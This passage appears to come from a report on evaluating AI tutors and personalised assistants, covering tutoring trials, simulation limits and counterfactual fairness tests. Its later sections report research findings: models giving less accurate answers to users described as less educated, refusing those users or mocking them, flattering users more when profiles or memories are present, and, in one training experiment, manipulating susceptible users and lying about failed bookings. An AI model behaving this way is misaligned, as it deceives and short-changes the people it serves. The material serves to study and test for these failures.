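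Park and colleagues measured satisfaction, which is easy to collect but is weak evidence of learning. *Pedagogy-driven Evaluation of Generative AI-powered Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) describes other substitutes for measuring learning. Some researchers score a tutor's reply by its similarity to a reference reply, which can give "Hello" a high score. Others have a language model judge the replies, usually for how helpful or human-like they are.

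### How well tutors work overall

Many studies have measured how much students learn from older tutoring systems. VanLehn's 2011 review covered 54 comparisons between these systems and teaching without tutoring. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, report that the average effect in that review was 0.58 standard deviations. Their own review of 50 evaluations found a median effect of 0.66, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 75th.

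The average effect depended heavily on the test used. It was 0.73 on tests written locally by researchers or teachers and 0.13 on standardised tests. Part of that gap comes from differences between the studies, because standardised tests appeared mostly in large trials of algebra software in American schools. But the gap also appeared within single studies. An early version of the algebra tutor raised scores by 0.99 on local problem-solving tests and by 0.36 on standardised ones. Local tests fit what the tutor teaches, so they are sensitive to real gains but also tend to overstate the tutor's benefit.

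John Pane of the RAND Corporation and colleagues published the best-known large trial in 2014. It compared schools using Cognitive Tutor Algebra I with schools teaching algebra as usual, and involved about 18,000 students in 147 schools. The Institute of Education Sciences, the research arm of the US Department of Education, reports no significant difference in the first year. In the second year, students at high schools using the tutor scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 58th. The estimate for middle schools was similar but not statistically significant.

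This is good evidence that schools can benefit from adopting the whole course. It is much weaker evidence about the user model, because the course also changed the textbook, the teachers' training and the use of class time. In the standard timetable, students spend three periods a week on group work and class teaching and two with the software. K-12 Dive reported that RAND couldn't determine whether the software or the programme's overall structure caused the gain. Kulik and Fletcher describe an earlier geometry study in which the same tutor raised scores by 0.96 standard deviations with an experienced teacher and lowered them by 0.23 with teachers who were new to it.

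In *Mastery Learning in Practice*, Israni, Sales and Pane (2018) found from the software's logs that students in the algebra trial often didn't follow the tutor's mastery rule either, and left sections without demonstrating mastery. At a Pittsburgh high school in the late 1990s, the tutor moved students on after a maximum number of problems, and on average only 18% of them had mastered every skill in a section by then. The tutor's mastery estimates still influenced which problems those students got, but for most of them the mastery threshold didn't decide when practice ended.

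Another reason for caution is that a tutor could have much of its effect with the user model switched off. The University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* page gives VanLehn's effect sizes as 0.76 for tutors that help with each step and 0.31 for programs that respond only to final answers. To tell a student that a step is wrong, a tutor needs a model of the subject but not an estimate of what the student knows.

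### Comparisons that isolate the adaptive part

*Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) describes an experiment that comes closer to testing whether adaptation helps. In the programming tutor, 21 students did 38 required exercises and stopped. Another 25 did the same exercises and then extra ones until they reached the mastery threshold for every rule. Of the students who practised to mastery, 56% scored at least 90% on the tests, compared with 24% of the others.

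But the mastery group also did an average of 29 extra exercises, about three-quarters more practice. To find out whether the user model helped, the researchers would have needed a third group that did as many extra exercises, assigned without using the estimates.

A later experiment with the same tutor improved the feedback for everyone. In the first experiment, the tutor had predicted an average score of 90% but students averaged 83%, apparently because some had learned rules that worked in the exercises and failed on the test. The team added feedback about the underlying facts, such as how data structures work. Students practised to mastery with either the old or the new version, and both groups needed about 39 problems. On the relevant test, 50% of students with the old version scored at least 90%, compared with 90% of students with the new one. The experiment had only 39 students, so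 the size of the gain is uncertain, but it came from better feedback, with no extra practice and no change to the user model.

Kulik and Fletcher separately analysed six reports that offer more direct evidence on whether help has to fit the person. Some control students read text drawn from the tutor's own material. Others watched a recording of another student's session, so they got the same kind of explanations and feedback, but in response to someone else's mistakes. The tutors' average advantage over these controls was only 0.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 over conventional teaching.

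Watching a recording is the closest these studies come to testing a system with the wrong user model. But the people watching also missed the chance to answer for themselves, which could explain some of the 0.18 advantage. That the advantage is so small suggests that much of a tutor's benefit comes from its explanations, which help even when they weren't written in response to the learner's own errors.

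Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to find a teaching policy, a rule that chooses the next activity from what the student has done so far. The program looks for the policy that earns the most reward, such as a point for each skill learned. In 2019, Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill reviewed 41 studies that compared such policies with another way of ordering activities. A learned policy beat every alternative in 21 studies, and ten found no significant difference. Most of the rest had mixed results or found a benefit only for weaker students.

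The benefit of learned policies depended heavily on what they had to choose. For flashcards and similar tasks, they did better in 11 of 14 studies. Psychologists have good models of how people forget separate facts, and the order of reviews is known to matter. When the choice was between types of activity, such as a worked example or a problem, four of ten studies found a general benefit and four found one only for weaker students. When the policy ordered topics that depend on one another, such as the parts of a course on fractions, no study found a clear benefit. This case is the hardest to model and the closest to what a general assistant would face when teaching.

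Many of the positive results came from weak comparisons. Of 24 studies that found a benefit for all or some students, 17 compared the learned policy only with random ordering or with other policies that nobody had shown to work well. Among studies that found no benefit, about half that proportion did so. Random ordering isn't always bad, since it happens to space out flashcards fairly evenly, but beating it doesn't show that a policy is better than a sensible rule such as "examples first, then problems".

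One of the oldest studies in the review, by Richard Atkinson in 1972, compared a program's choices with students' own, which few later studies did. Students who chose which German words to practise did 53% better than students who got words at random, while students whose words the program chose did 108% better. Students' own choices therefore achieved about half of the program's gain without any user model. An assistant's developer should want to know how well users do when they simply say what they need.

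A newer trial had a more positive result on a harder problem. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested an algorithm that personalised the order of practice problems in a programming course. Each module had 40 problems and homework typically required 15, so the algorithm had many to choose from. Students who used it scored 0.156 standard deviations higher than a control group on a certification exam, or 0.150 after adjusting for background, school and grade.

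The paper equates this with six to nine months of schooling. It is also a move from the 50th percentile to the 56th, which sounds much smaller. The result is still some of the best recent evidence that choosing problems for each person can help, though a different fixed order might close part of the gap.

### What simulated students can test

Trials with people are slow, so researchers often try a tutor on simulated students first. In *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students*, Zhang and MacLellan used 30 programs that learned to do fractions from examples and feedback. In 2021, they ran these programs through a fractions tutor with 80 problems of each of three types and compared rules for when to stop practice.

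| Stopping rule | Problems given, per type |
| --- | --- |
| None | 80 |
| Three right answers in a row | 16 to 24 |
| Bayesian knowledge tracing, default values | fewer than 5 |

A programming error made knowledge tracing look very efficient until Zhang and MacLellan checked what the simulated students could do. Whenever a student completed any step in a problem, the software updated its estimates for all the skills in that type of problem. As a result, it counted some students as having mastered a skill when the error rate on it was still 77%. The code had been used at a university summer school for two years without anyone noticing the error.

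Simulated students can show how quickly a tracing model reaches a decision and expose decisions that make no sense. They are less reliable as substitutes for particular people. Across 14 skills, learning rates estimated from the simulation correlated at about 0.65 with those estimated from human data, but guess and slip rates showed no notable correlation.

Simulated students are least informative when they share the tracing model's assumptions. Students simulated with Bayesian knowledge tracing never forget, and they all learn the skill eventually, so the simulation can't show that a tutor neglects review or leaves some students wheel-spinning. Doroudi and colleagues found that before several disappointing trials, simulations each based on a single model of learning had overestimated the new policy.

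They recommend testing a policy on several different models and trusting it only if it does well on all of them. This helps, but in one of their own experiments, a policy for a fractions tutor looked better than the alternative under several models and then made no significant difference to real students. Those students differed from the students in the earlier data and saw the problems in a different order.

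Using language models to simulate users raises the same problem, but it is harder to see because nobody writes down the simulation's assumptions about how people learn or ask for help. Scarlatos and colleagues' tracing method worked noticeably better with simulated students than with real ones.

### Benchmarks and real conversations

Benchmarks for AI tutors often test scaffolding, temporary support that leaves part of the work to the learner and fades as skill grows. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined whether students respond to scaffolding in practice as they do in the benchmarks. For the study, GPT-5-mini rated more than 9,000 conversations from nine datasets for "uptake", on a scale from −1 to 1. A student who answers the tutor's questions and tries its suggestions scores close to 1, while one who ignores them and pursues something else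 scores close to −1.

| Source of the conversations | Datasets | Average uptake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tutoring benchmarks | 4 | 0.59 to 0.80 |
| Deployed chatbots designed to scaffold | 3 | 0.30 to 0.68 |
| Deployed chatbots without scaffolding | 2 | −0.07 to −0.02 |

The 0.68 comes from a dataset filtered for good examples of learning. In the other two datasets from scaffolding chatbots, uptake was 0.30 and 0.36. A tutor can therefore do well on a benchmark by asking good questions, yet have students who don't answer them.

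The simulated students in the benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, because one benchmark contains real students talking to human tutors, and its uptake was 0.76. Even with real students throughout, the four benchmarks would still differ from the deployed chatbots, because the tutor opens with a set problem and leads the conversation, whereas students start the conversation with the chatbots and can leave whenever they like.

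The ratings are rough, since two people who checked a sample agreed with about 79% of them. Neagu and colleagues also point out that low uptake doesn't mean low learning. A benchmark for general assistants should include users who ignore guiding questions, change the subject, return after two days or want only the answer.

### A test plan for an assistant

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an assistant that teaches spreadsheet formulas should adjust its explanations to an estimate of what each user knows. The developer can start with the easiest check, which is to vary the estimate and see whether the explanations change. If they barely change, there is no adaptation to test on people yet.

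If the explanations do differ, the developer can randomly assign users who want to learn to three groups:

| Group | What the assistant uses | What the comparison with the adaptive group shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive | The person's own record | |
| Non-adaptive | No record, and the best single style for everyone | Whether adapting beats a good default |
| Swapped | The record of another participant, chosen at random | Whether it matters that the record is about this person |

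The swapped group gets the same mix of simple and advanced explanations as the adaptive group, but each person gets explanations chosen for someone else. If both groups do equally well and beat the non-adaptive group, something other than knowledge of the user is helping. If the swapped group does worst, the developer also learns how much harm a mistaken estimate does. Only the estimates of spreadsheet knowledge should be swapped, and participants should agree beforehand that the assistant may misjudge their level.

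To measure the outcome, the developer should give each person a new table a week or two later and have them look up a price in it before receiving any help. The delay matters because an early advantage can shrink. In one trial of a biology tutor, the advantage fell from 0.71 standard deviations right after the sessions to 0.36 one to two weeks later. The developer should also report how many people in each group never came back, because if frustrated users drop out of one group, that group's average will look too good. For people who only want a finished price list, a separate trial could measure whether the list was correct and how long it took.

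Such a trial has to be large. If half the learners are novices and the assistant misjudges a quarter of all learners, Tetzlaff and colleagues' figures imply that adapting beats giving everyone high support by about 0.10 standard deviations. A trial needs about 1,650 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The adaptive group's expected lead over the swapped group is slightly larger, at 0.12, because a random record is right half the time, and detecting it takes about 1,150 people in each group. If only 40% return for the delayed task, the developer has to start with about 4,100 per group to detect the smaller difference. Most university studies could not recruit that many people, but a company with millions of users easily could.

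An average can hide a benefit to one group and harm to another. Shen (2019), in *Improving Learning & Reducing Time*, found that a learned policy significantly improved learning for one type of student, while others learned regardless of which policy they had. The developer should give a short knowledge test before the trial and report results separately for people with low and high scores. The developer should also fix these groups in advance, since anyone who checks twenty groups will probably find a difference in one by chance. Detecting a difference in effect between two halves of the sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

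*When to stop.* The developer should also set the number of participants beforehand. Someone who checks the results at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result has about a 14% chance of declaring a useless feature effective, instead of 5%. Standard methods exist for planning early checks without this problem. A trial that deliberately gives people the wrong explanations should include an early check for harm.

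The plan also needs a rule for dropping the feature. For example, the developer could decide that a gain below 0.10 standard deviations doesn't justify keeping a record of what people know. If 1,650 people per group finished the trial, a measured gain of 0.02 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.09. The whole interval would be below 0.10, so the developer should switch the adaptation off.

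## Testing whether people judged less able are treated worse

A low estimate of what someone knows can lead an assistant to explain things more simply, but it can also lead it to give that person a worse answer. A trial that measures learning won't detect the worse answer when the person only wanted information.

Suppose someone asks whether it's safe to take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, and combining it with some of these drugs can damage the kidneys. An assistant that has judged the person to be poorly educated might reply in any of these ways:

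| Reply | How it treats the person |
| --- | --- |
| "Best not to. It can push your blood pressure up, and with some tablets it can harm your kidneys. Ask a pharmacist what to take instead." | Fairly: simpler words, same facts |
| "Yes, that's fine." | Inaccurately |
| "I can't discuss medicines," although other users get an answer | By withholding information |
| "This is tricky for people like you, so I'll go slowly," followed by the facts | With condescension |
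| "You know your own body, so trust your instincts." | By misleading them with flattery |

In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that the wording and complexity of an answer may depend on who asks, but the facts should not. Any simpler answer leaves something out, so a developer needs a rule for what to omit. One sensible rule is to keep any detail that would change what the person does. For example, the answer about ibuprofen can leave out how the drug affects the kidneys but has to keep the warning.

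### The same questions with different biographies

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues looked for what they called sandbagging, where a model endorses misconceptions or gives wrong information when the user seems less educated. They asked models questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, and described the user as "very educated" or "very uneducated". The models answered less accurately for users described as uneducated.

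*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) points out that this work tested models that weren't publicly available on a single set of questions. The earlier work also reported no baseline, so nobody can tell whether the models did worse than usual for one group or better than usual for the other.

Their own study tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. Each model answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 science exam questions, each presented either alone or after a short biography of the user. Refusals counted against accuracy.

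Some of the biographies were close to caricature. One described Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'" and liked to fish and whittle. All three models did significantly worse on TruthfulQA for the less educated users than when given no biography. But Jimmy differed from the educated American, a neuroscientist from Harvard, in dialect and hobbies as well as schooling, so any of these could have caused the worse results.

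A further experiment used pairs of biographies that differed only in education. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model and questions | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
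| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

On science questions, Claude was 25 points less accurate for the less educated Iranian user than for the more educated one, while the gap between the two American users was only about 2 points. GPT-4 showed no significant difference.

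Llama 3 did worse on science after every biography, and its score was lower for the educated American than for the less educated one. That looks more like distraction by irrelevant text than a reaction to education. So the cleanest experiment supports the paper's conclusion for only one of the three models. In another comparison, though, GPT-4 also scored 2 to 3 points lower on science questions from less educated users.

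Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.0% from less educated Americans and 3.6% when no biography was given. The other two models refused less than 2% in every case. Claude wouldn't tell one of these users on which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, although it told everyone else. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users and in under 1% of those to highly educated users.

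Some of these replies are in the first person, as if Claude were the villager in the biography. One reply about investing mentions "my village". The biography and the question ran together in one prompt, so the model may have taken the biography as a role to play. The user gets a bad answer either way, but if the model did confuse the two, the developer may be able to fix the problem by clearly marking which text describes the user.

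### Later models and other signals

Akpinar and colleagues ran the closest later test. They put a one-line description of the person before each factual question and varied the reading level it implied. They tested three Claude models, instructing each to act as an objective question-answering assistant.

| Model | Biomedical questions, advanced reader | Biomedical questions, basic reader | Graduate-level science, advanced reader | Graduate-level science, basic reader |
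| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.8% | 31.0% | 36.0% | 32.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.9% | 44.5% | 38.5% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.2% | 51.1% | 53.8% | 48.5% |

Only the gaps of 10 and 5 points are statistically significant. The newer Sonnet model treated readers more equally on biomedical questions but not on graduate-level science. Some descriptions of basic readers also mentioned "a young student", so the models may have been reacting to age.

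The instruction to be objective is a safeguard that is easy to add. An unrelated description of the user shifted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on a set of short factual questions by 22% without the instruction and by 0.3% with it. The researchers also examined 2,000 cases in which an unrelated description changed whether the answer was right. In 868 of them, the response included a claim not to know something, and in 206 the model refused because the question seemed irrelevant to the person. For example, one model refused to answer when a user described as a professional swimmer asked who invented the hovercraft.

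Accuracy on short questions can't show whether a longer answer has lost its substance. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* (Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gave five open-weight models 500 questions from ten subjects, with and without a statement such as "I am blind and use a screen reader." After that statement, one model replaced almost all the equations in its explanation of the Higgs boson with metaphors. Screen readers can handle properly formatted mathematics, so a blind physicist needs only the formatting changed.

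Across the study, the reading level of the answers fell by less than one school grade, while the scores for lost technical content were much larger. Physics had the highest combined score for lost content and condescending tone but one of the smallest changes in reading level, so a developer who measured only readability would miss these problems.

The size of the loss is less certain because the content scores can't go below zero, so they register losses but not gains. Two answers to the same question will differ even when nothing about the user has changed, and these scores would count some of that difference as loss. The fair measure is how much more the answers differ when the user mentions a disability. Upadhyay and colleagues report the same pattern in a smaller test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.

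How the assistant learns about the person also matters. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) compared users who stated their race or nationality with users who conveyed it through dialect. The two open-weight models refused more often when a user said he was Black, but almost never refused requests written in African American English. Their answers to the dialect prompts were also slightly closer to the reference text, though less guarded on sensitive subjects.

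*A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) found that Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, was more likely to give low-quality answers to prompts in minority dialects of English, especially if the prompts contained typos. *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that models tend to match the organisation and vocabulary of the prompt. Someone who asks for help with an email because they write poor English may therefore get a weaker email.

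Gaps sometimes favour less educated people. In a test of predictions about drug side effects, *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) found that GPT-4o was less accurate for highly educated personas.

None of these studies repeats the comparison of education levels on the strongest models of late 2026. The large gap in Claude 3 Opus is therefore a reason to test current models, but we can't infer from it how they behave.

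### Estimates that confirm themselves

An assistant may underestimate someone because of a stereotype. If it then gives them only easy material, they may never get a chance to show that the estimate was wrong. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2024), models acting as teachers chose explanations of different difficulty depending on the student's race, gender, disability or income.

Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 20% chance that the job applicant from earlier sections is already advanced with spreadsheets. Advanced users get its easy questions right 98% of the time, and beginners get them right 90% of the time. On its hard questions, the figures are 80% and 20%. Bayes' theorem gives these estimates for an applicant who really is advanced:

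| What the applicant does | Estimated chance of being advanced |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| Gets five easy questions right | 28% |
| Gets one hard question right | 50% |
| Gets two hard questions right | 80% |
| Slips on one easy question | 5% |

Five right answers to easy questions hardly raise the estimate of a person's ability, because a beginner would probably have got them right too, but a single slip lowers it a lot. An estimate that is too low therefore rises only slowly on easy material.

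If the assistant overestimates someone, it will usually find out when the person gets hard questions wrong. Underestimates are harder to detect, which is a reason to try harder material from time to time, particularly when the estimate of a person's ability is low and rests on little evidence. The earlier advice to start with slightly too much support still makes sense, provided the support fades.

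The same thing can happen in conversation, even when the assistant sets no questions. A user who gets an answer without technical terms will probably write a follow-up without them, which looks like further evidence that the user is a beginner. To avoid this, an assistant should give less weight to the wording of a message that follows its own simplified answer. It can also mention that a more technical version is available.

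### When a fair rule serves slower learners worse

Tutoring systems can serve some students worse than others even without any information about the students' backgrounds. In simulations for their 2019 paper *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, Doroudi and Brunskill found that knowledge tracing was much fairer than giving everyone the same amount of practice. But it could still serve some students worse if its parameters came from a whole population or if it relied on wrong assumptions about how people learn.

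The average and slower students from the worked example show why. The slower student is less likely to know the skill at the start (10% versus 30%) and learns it more slowly (2% versus 10% per opportunity), but practice ends for both after three right answers in a row. The table gives the chance that a student still lacks the skill when practice ends.

| Rule for ending practice | Average student | Slower student |
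| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten problems for everyone | 24% | 74% |
| Three right answers in a row | 3% | 21% |

Both students do much better under the second rule. But the slower student spends longer without the skill, and so has more chances to guess right three times in a row and be moved on. The gap between the two students' chances of finishing without the skill falls from 50 percentage points to 18, but it grows in relative terms. Under the first rule, the slower student is three times as likely as the average student to finish without the skill, and under the second, more than six times as likely. Whether the second rule is fairer depends on whether one compares the absolute or the relative gap.

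A tutor could require more evidence before it ends practice, or estimate each student's learning rate as Corbett and Anderson did. The first change would give faster students more practice they don't need, and the second would require more data.

Developers also have to decide which groups to compare. Ryan Baker and Aaron Hawn's review *Algorithmic Bias in Education* found that researchers had mostly studied race, gender and nationality, and paid less attention to disability and social class. A system may well treat a group unfairly without anyone having checked.

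### Misleading the people who are easiest to mislead

An assistant that learns from users' approval could identify which users reward bad advice and give it only to them, which would be worse than giving some people less accurate answers.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this behaviour by training Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users, played by another language model. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. Most simulated users gave high ratings to responsible advice. The rest, as few as 2% in one version, gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged them. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

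The researchers collected conversations, trained the model towards replies with good ratings and away from those with bad ones, and repeated the process. The model learned to encourage the susceptible users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. No one had told it to look for gullible people, but treating the two groups differently earned the best ratings. The result held even when the descriptions didn't say that the susceptible users were gullible.

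When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. An average over all users would also hide most of the harm, because even if the model misled every susceptible user, that would be only 2% of conversations. A test with 100 randomly chosen users would have a 13% chance of including no susceptible users.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety training data hardly reduced it, even when that data made up three-quarters of the total, though it improved scores on some safety tests. Another approach used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a travel-booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying that failed bookings had gone through, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

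There are good reasons not to read this as a description of real assistants. The users and their ratings were artificial, and the model was small and trained for high ratings much more directly than a careful developer would train one. The descriptions also made the two groups easy to tell apart. Williams and colleagues themselves call the setup unrealistic in a further setting, where users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time.

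But the effect can arise even if most users are unlike the simulated ones, as long as a few reward bad advice and the model can recognise them. An assistant's memory could help it do this. The model had been through safety training before the experiment, and larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned harmful behaviour in the same way.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on user ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. A milder failure, sycophancy, has reached real users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered and agreed with people too readily.

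### Memory and flattery

Several studies have tested whether information about the user makes sycophancy worse. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for about two weeks. The researchers then asked five models about ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person had done anything wrong.

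The models answered with no information, with a student's past conversations, or with a memory profile summarising those conversations. The last two columns give the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies with no information | Change with past conversations | Change with a memory profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
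| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For three of the models, a summary of the conversations increased sycophancy far more than the conversations themselves did. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) also found that memory systems increased sycophancy more than plain chat history did, and that extracting memories accounted for a substantial part of the increase. In the study by Jain and colleagues, however, the memory profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. They suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information in the profile.

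In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models invented user profiles but no instructions for using them. On similar questions from Reddit, the profiles made the replies more comforting but didn't change how much blame the models put on the user. This fits the idea that the instruction causes much of the flattery, though the studies also differed in their models, profiles and scoring.

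The other results depended on the situation. When people asked for personal advice, models given a profile were more likely to challenge how the person had framed the problem. In debates, profiles made models more open to the user's opinion. On questions with a correct answer, profiles didn't consistently make models more likely to accept a user's wrong answer.

The largest test is in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta. It used 3,298 messages, each written for an invented person and containing a claim that called for correction or caution. Putting that person's profile directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Using someone else's profile made little difference.

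All 14 models became more agreeable, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effect was no smaller when the stakes were high, but it was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. A test that puts the profile far back in the text may therefore underestimate the problem.

These people were invented too, and the messages were designed to invite agreement. The 7 points are useful for comparing models, but they don't estimate how often users are flattered. Jain and colleagues used real conversations, but from only 38 students, and the conflicts were not the students' own.

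None of these studies measures whether people judged less able get more flattery. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, even without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from people who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement and 14% from people who seemed open to it. A high estimate of someone's knowledge can also be a problem. *PersistBench* (2026) describes models deferring to clearly wrong opinions because the user was listed as an expert in stored memory. A test should therefore include people the assistant rates highly.

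### How to run a counterfactual test

To look for unequal treatment, a developer can run the counterfactual test from the previous section in five steps:

1. *Choose questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on who asks.* In *DRIFTLENS* (2026), people checked whether the description of the user was relevant to each question. They judged it irrelevant in 87% of cases, and the researchers removed the others. A question about drug doses would fail this check if one of the two users was a child.
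2. *Write versions that differ in one trait.* For example, one user finished a degree and the other left school at 16, with the same job, hobbies and style of writing. The developer should also include a version with no description and one with an irrelevant description of the same length, to catch models that any extra text distracts.
3. *Put the information where the assistant would find it.* If it normally comes from stored memory, the test should use stored memory. A separate test can convey the trait through spelling or dialect.
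4. *Test one reply at a time.* *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) points out that nobody can replay a whole chat with a different user, because once the first reply changes, the person's next message might change too.
5. *Score the replies without knowing which user they were for.* The scorer should record wrong answers and refusals separately, and judge missing facts and condescension separately from reading level.

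Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 questions for each user, getting 90% right for the graduate and 86% for the person who left school at 16.

| | Right for the school leaver | Wrong for the school leaver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right for the graduate | 830 | 70 |
| Wrong for the graduate | 30 | 70 |

On 900 questions, both users got a right answer or both got a wrong one, so those questions don't favour either user. The evidence is in the other 100, called discordant pairs. If the description made no difference, these should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

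$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(70-30)^2}{70+30} = 16$$

Here b and c are the counts of the two kinds of discordant pair. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so 16 indicates a clear difference. A split this uneven is as unlikely as getting at least 70 heads or at least 70 tails in 100 coin tosses, which happens less than once in 10,000 tries.

With only 100 questions and the same percentages, there would be 7 and 3 discordant pairs, and the statistic would be 1.6. Ten coin tosses split 7 to 3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, so this result doesn't show whether the assistant is fair. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2 points in the school leaver's favour to 10 points in the graduate's.

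The developer should choose the number of questions according to the smallest gap that matters. If a tenth of the pairs are discordant, about 500 questions give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 4 points. Detecting a gap of 1 point takes nearly 8,000.

Asking 100 questions ten times each gives less information than asking 1,000 different questions once, because results for the same question tend to be similar. In Upadhyay and colleagues' data, nearly half of the variation in the content scores was between questions. At that level, ten repeats of 100 questions give only about as much information as 200 different questions asked once. Repeating questions still reduces random variation, but the developer should average the results for each question before comparing users.

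*Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) made 928 comparisons of how four models chose or wrote explanations for students from different backgrounds. Chance alone would have produced about 46 significant results, but 209 remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

Random sampling won't reveal the kind of targeting of susceptible users that Williams and colleagues produced. The test should include users who say they trust the assistant completely, who are lonely, or who believe something false, matched with users without these traits. The developer should rerun the test whenever training on user ratings changes the model.

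If the test finds a gap, the developer can have the assistant write the answer in two steps. It first works out the facts without any information about the user, then adapts the wording. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly suggest that assistants might leave profiles out when a task requires correcting someone. The two-step method won't work for questions where the user's circumstances affect the answer. In the ibuprofen example, the first step requires information about which tablets the person takes, but not about when they left school.

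## Showing users what has been inferred and limiting its use

Unlike a developer running counterfactual tests, a user sees only one answer. Someone who gets a simplified explanation seldom knows that a low estimate of their knowledge caused it, so they have no reason to correct the estimate. Tutoring researchers have worked on this problem since the mid-1990s by building open learner models, user models that the person can see and sometimes dispute or edit.

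### Skill bars

The simplest open learner model is a row of bars, one for each skill. In the Cognitive Tutors, a bar grows with the estimate from knowledge tracing and turns gold when the student has mastered the skill. Each bar in SQL-Tutor has a green part for what the student has shown they understand, a red part for what they have got wrong, and a white part for what they haven't covered.

SQL-Tutor checks students' work against hundreds of rules but shows students only six bars. Bull and Kay (2013), in *Open Learner Models as Drivers for Metacognitive Processes*, explain that it would be hard to present hundreds of rules meaningfully to a student. The bars summarize the user model, so they can hide an error in a single rule.

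Seeing the bars seems to help weaker students most. Mitrovic and Martin (2007) report in *Evaluating the Effect of Open Student Models on Self-Assessment* that less able students who could see their model did significantly better than similar students who couldn't. An earlier study with SQL-Tutor found no significant difference in test scores overall, and only the weaker students gained. A benefit that appears in only part of a sample can be due to chance, but this one appeared in both studies.

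Later versions asked students in an equation-solving tutor to rate their own skill before they saw the skill bars move. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (Conati, Porayska-Pomsta and Mavrikis, 2018) cites this design as having significantly improved learning. It did so in a first classroom experiment with 62 students, but in a second, larger experiment the bars made no overall difference. There, they helped only when students also helped choose their next problems, which gave them a use for the information.

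There is also some evidence that people judge their own performance more accurately after seeing their model. In *Impact of Open Social Student Modeling on Self-Assessment of Performance*, Somyürek and Brusilovsky (2015) followed graduate students through 11 weeks of a database course. Seeing the model improved the students' self-assessment, whether or not it also showed how their classmates were doing.

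### What students make of the bars

Students often look at the skill bars but don't always understand them. Long and Aleven's *Students' Understanding of Their Student Model* (2011) surveyed 47 high-school students who had used Cognitive Tutors for at least three years. Of these, 28 looked at the bars after every problem, and 30 sometimes disagreed with them.

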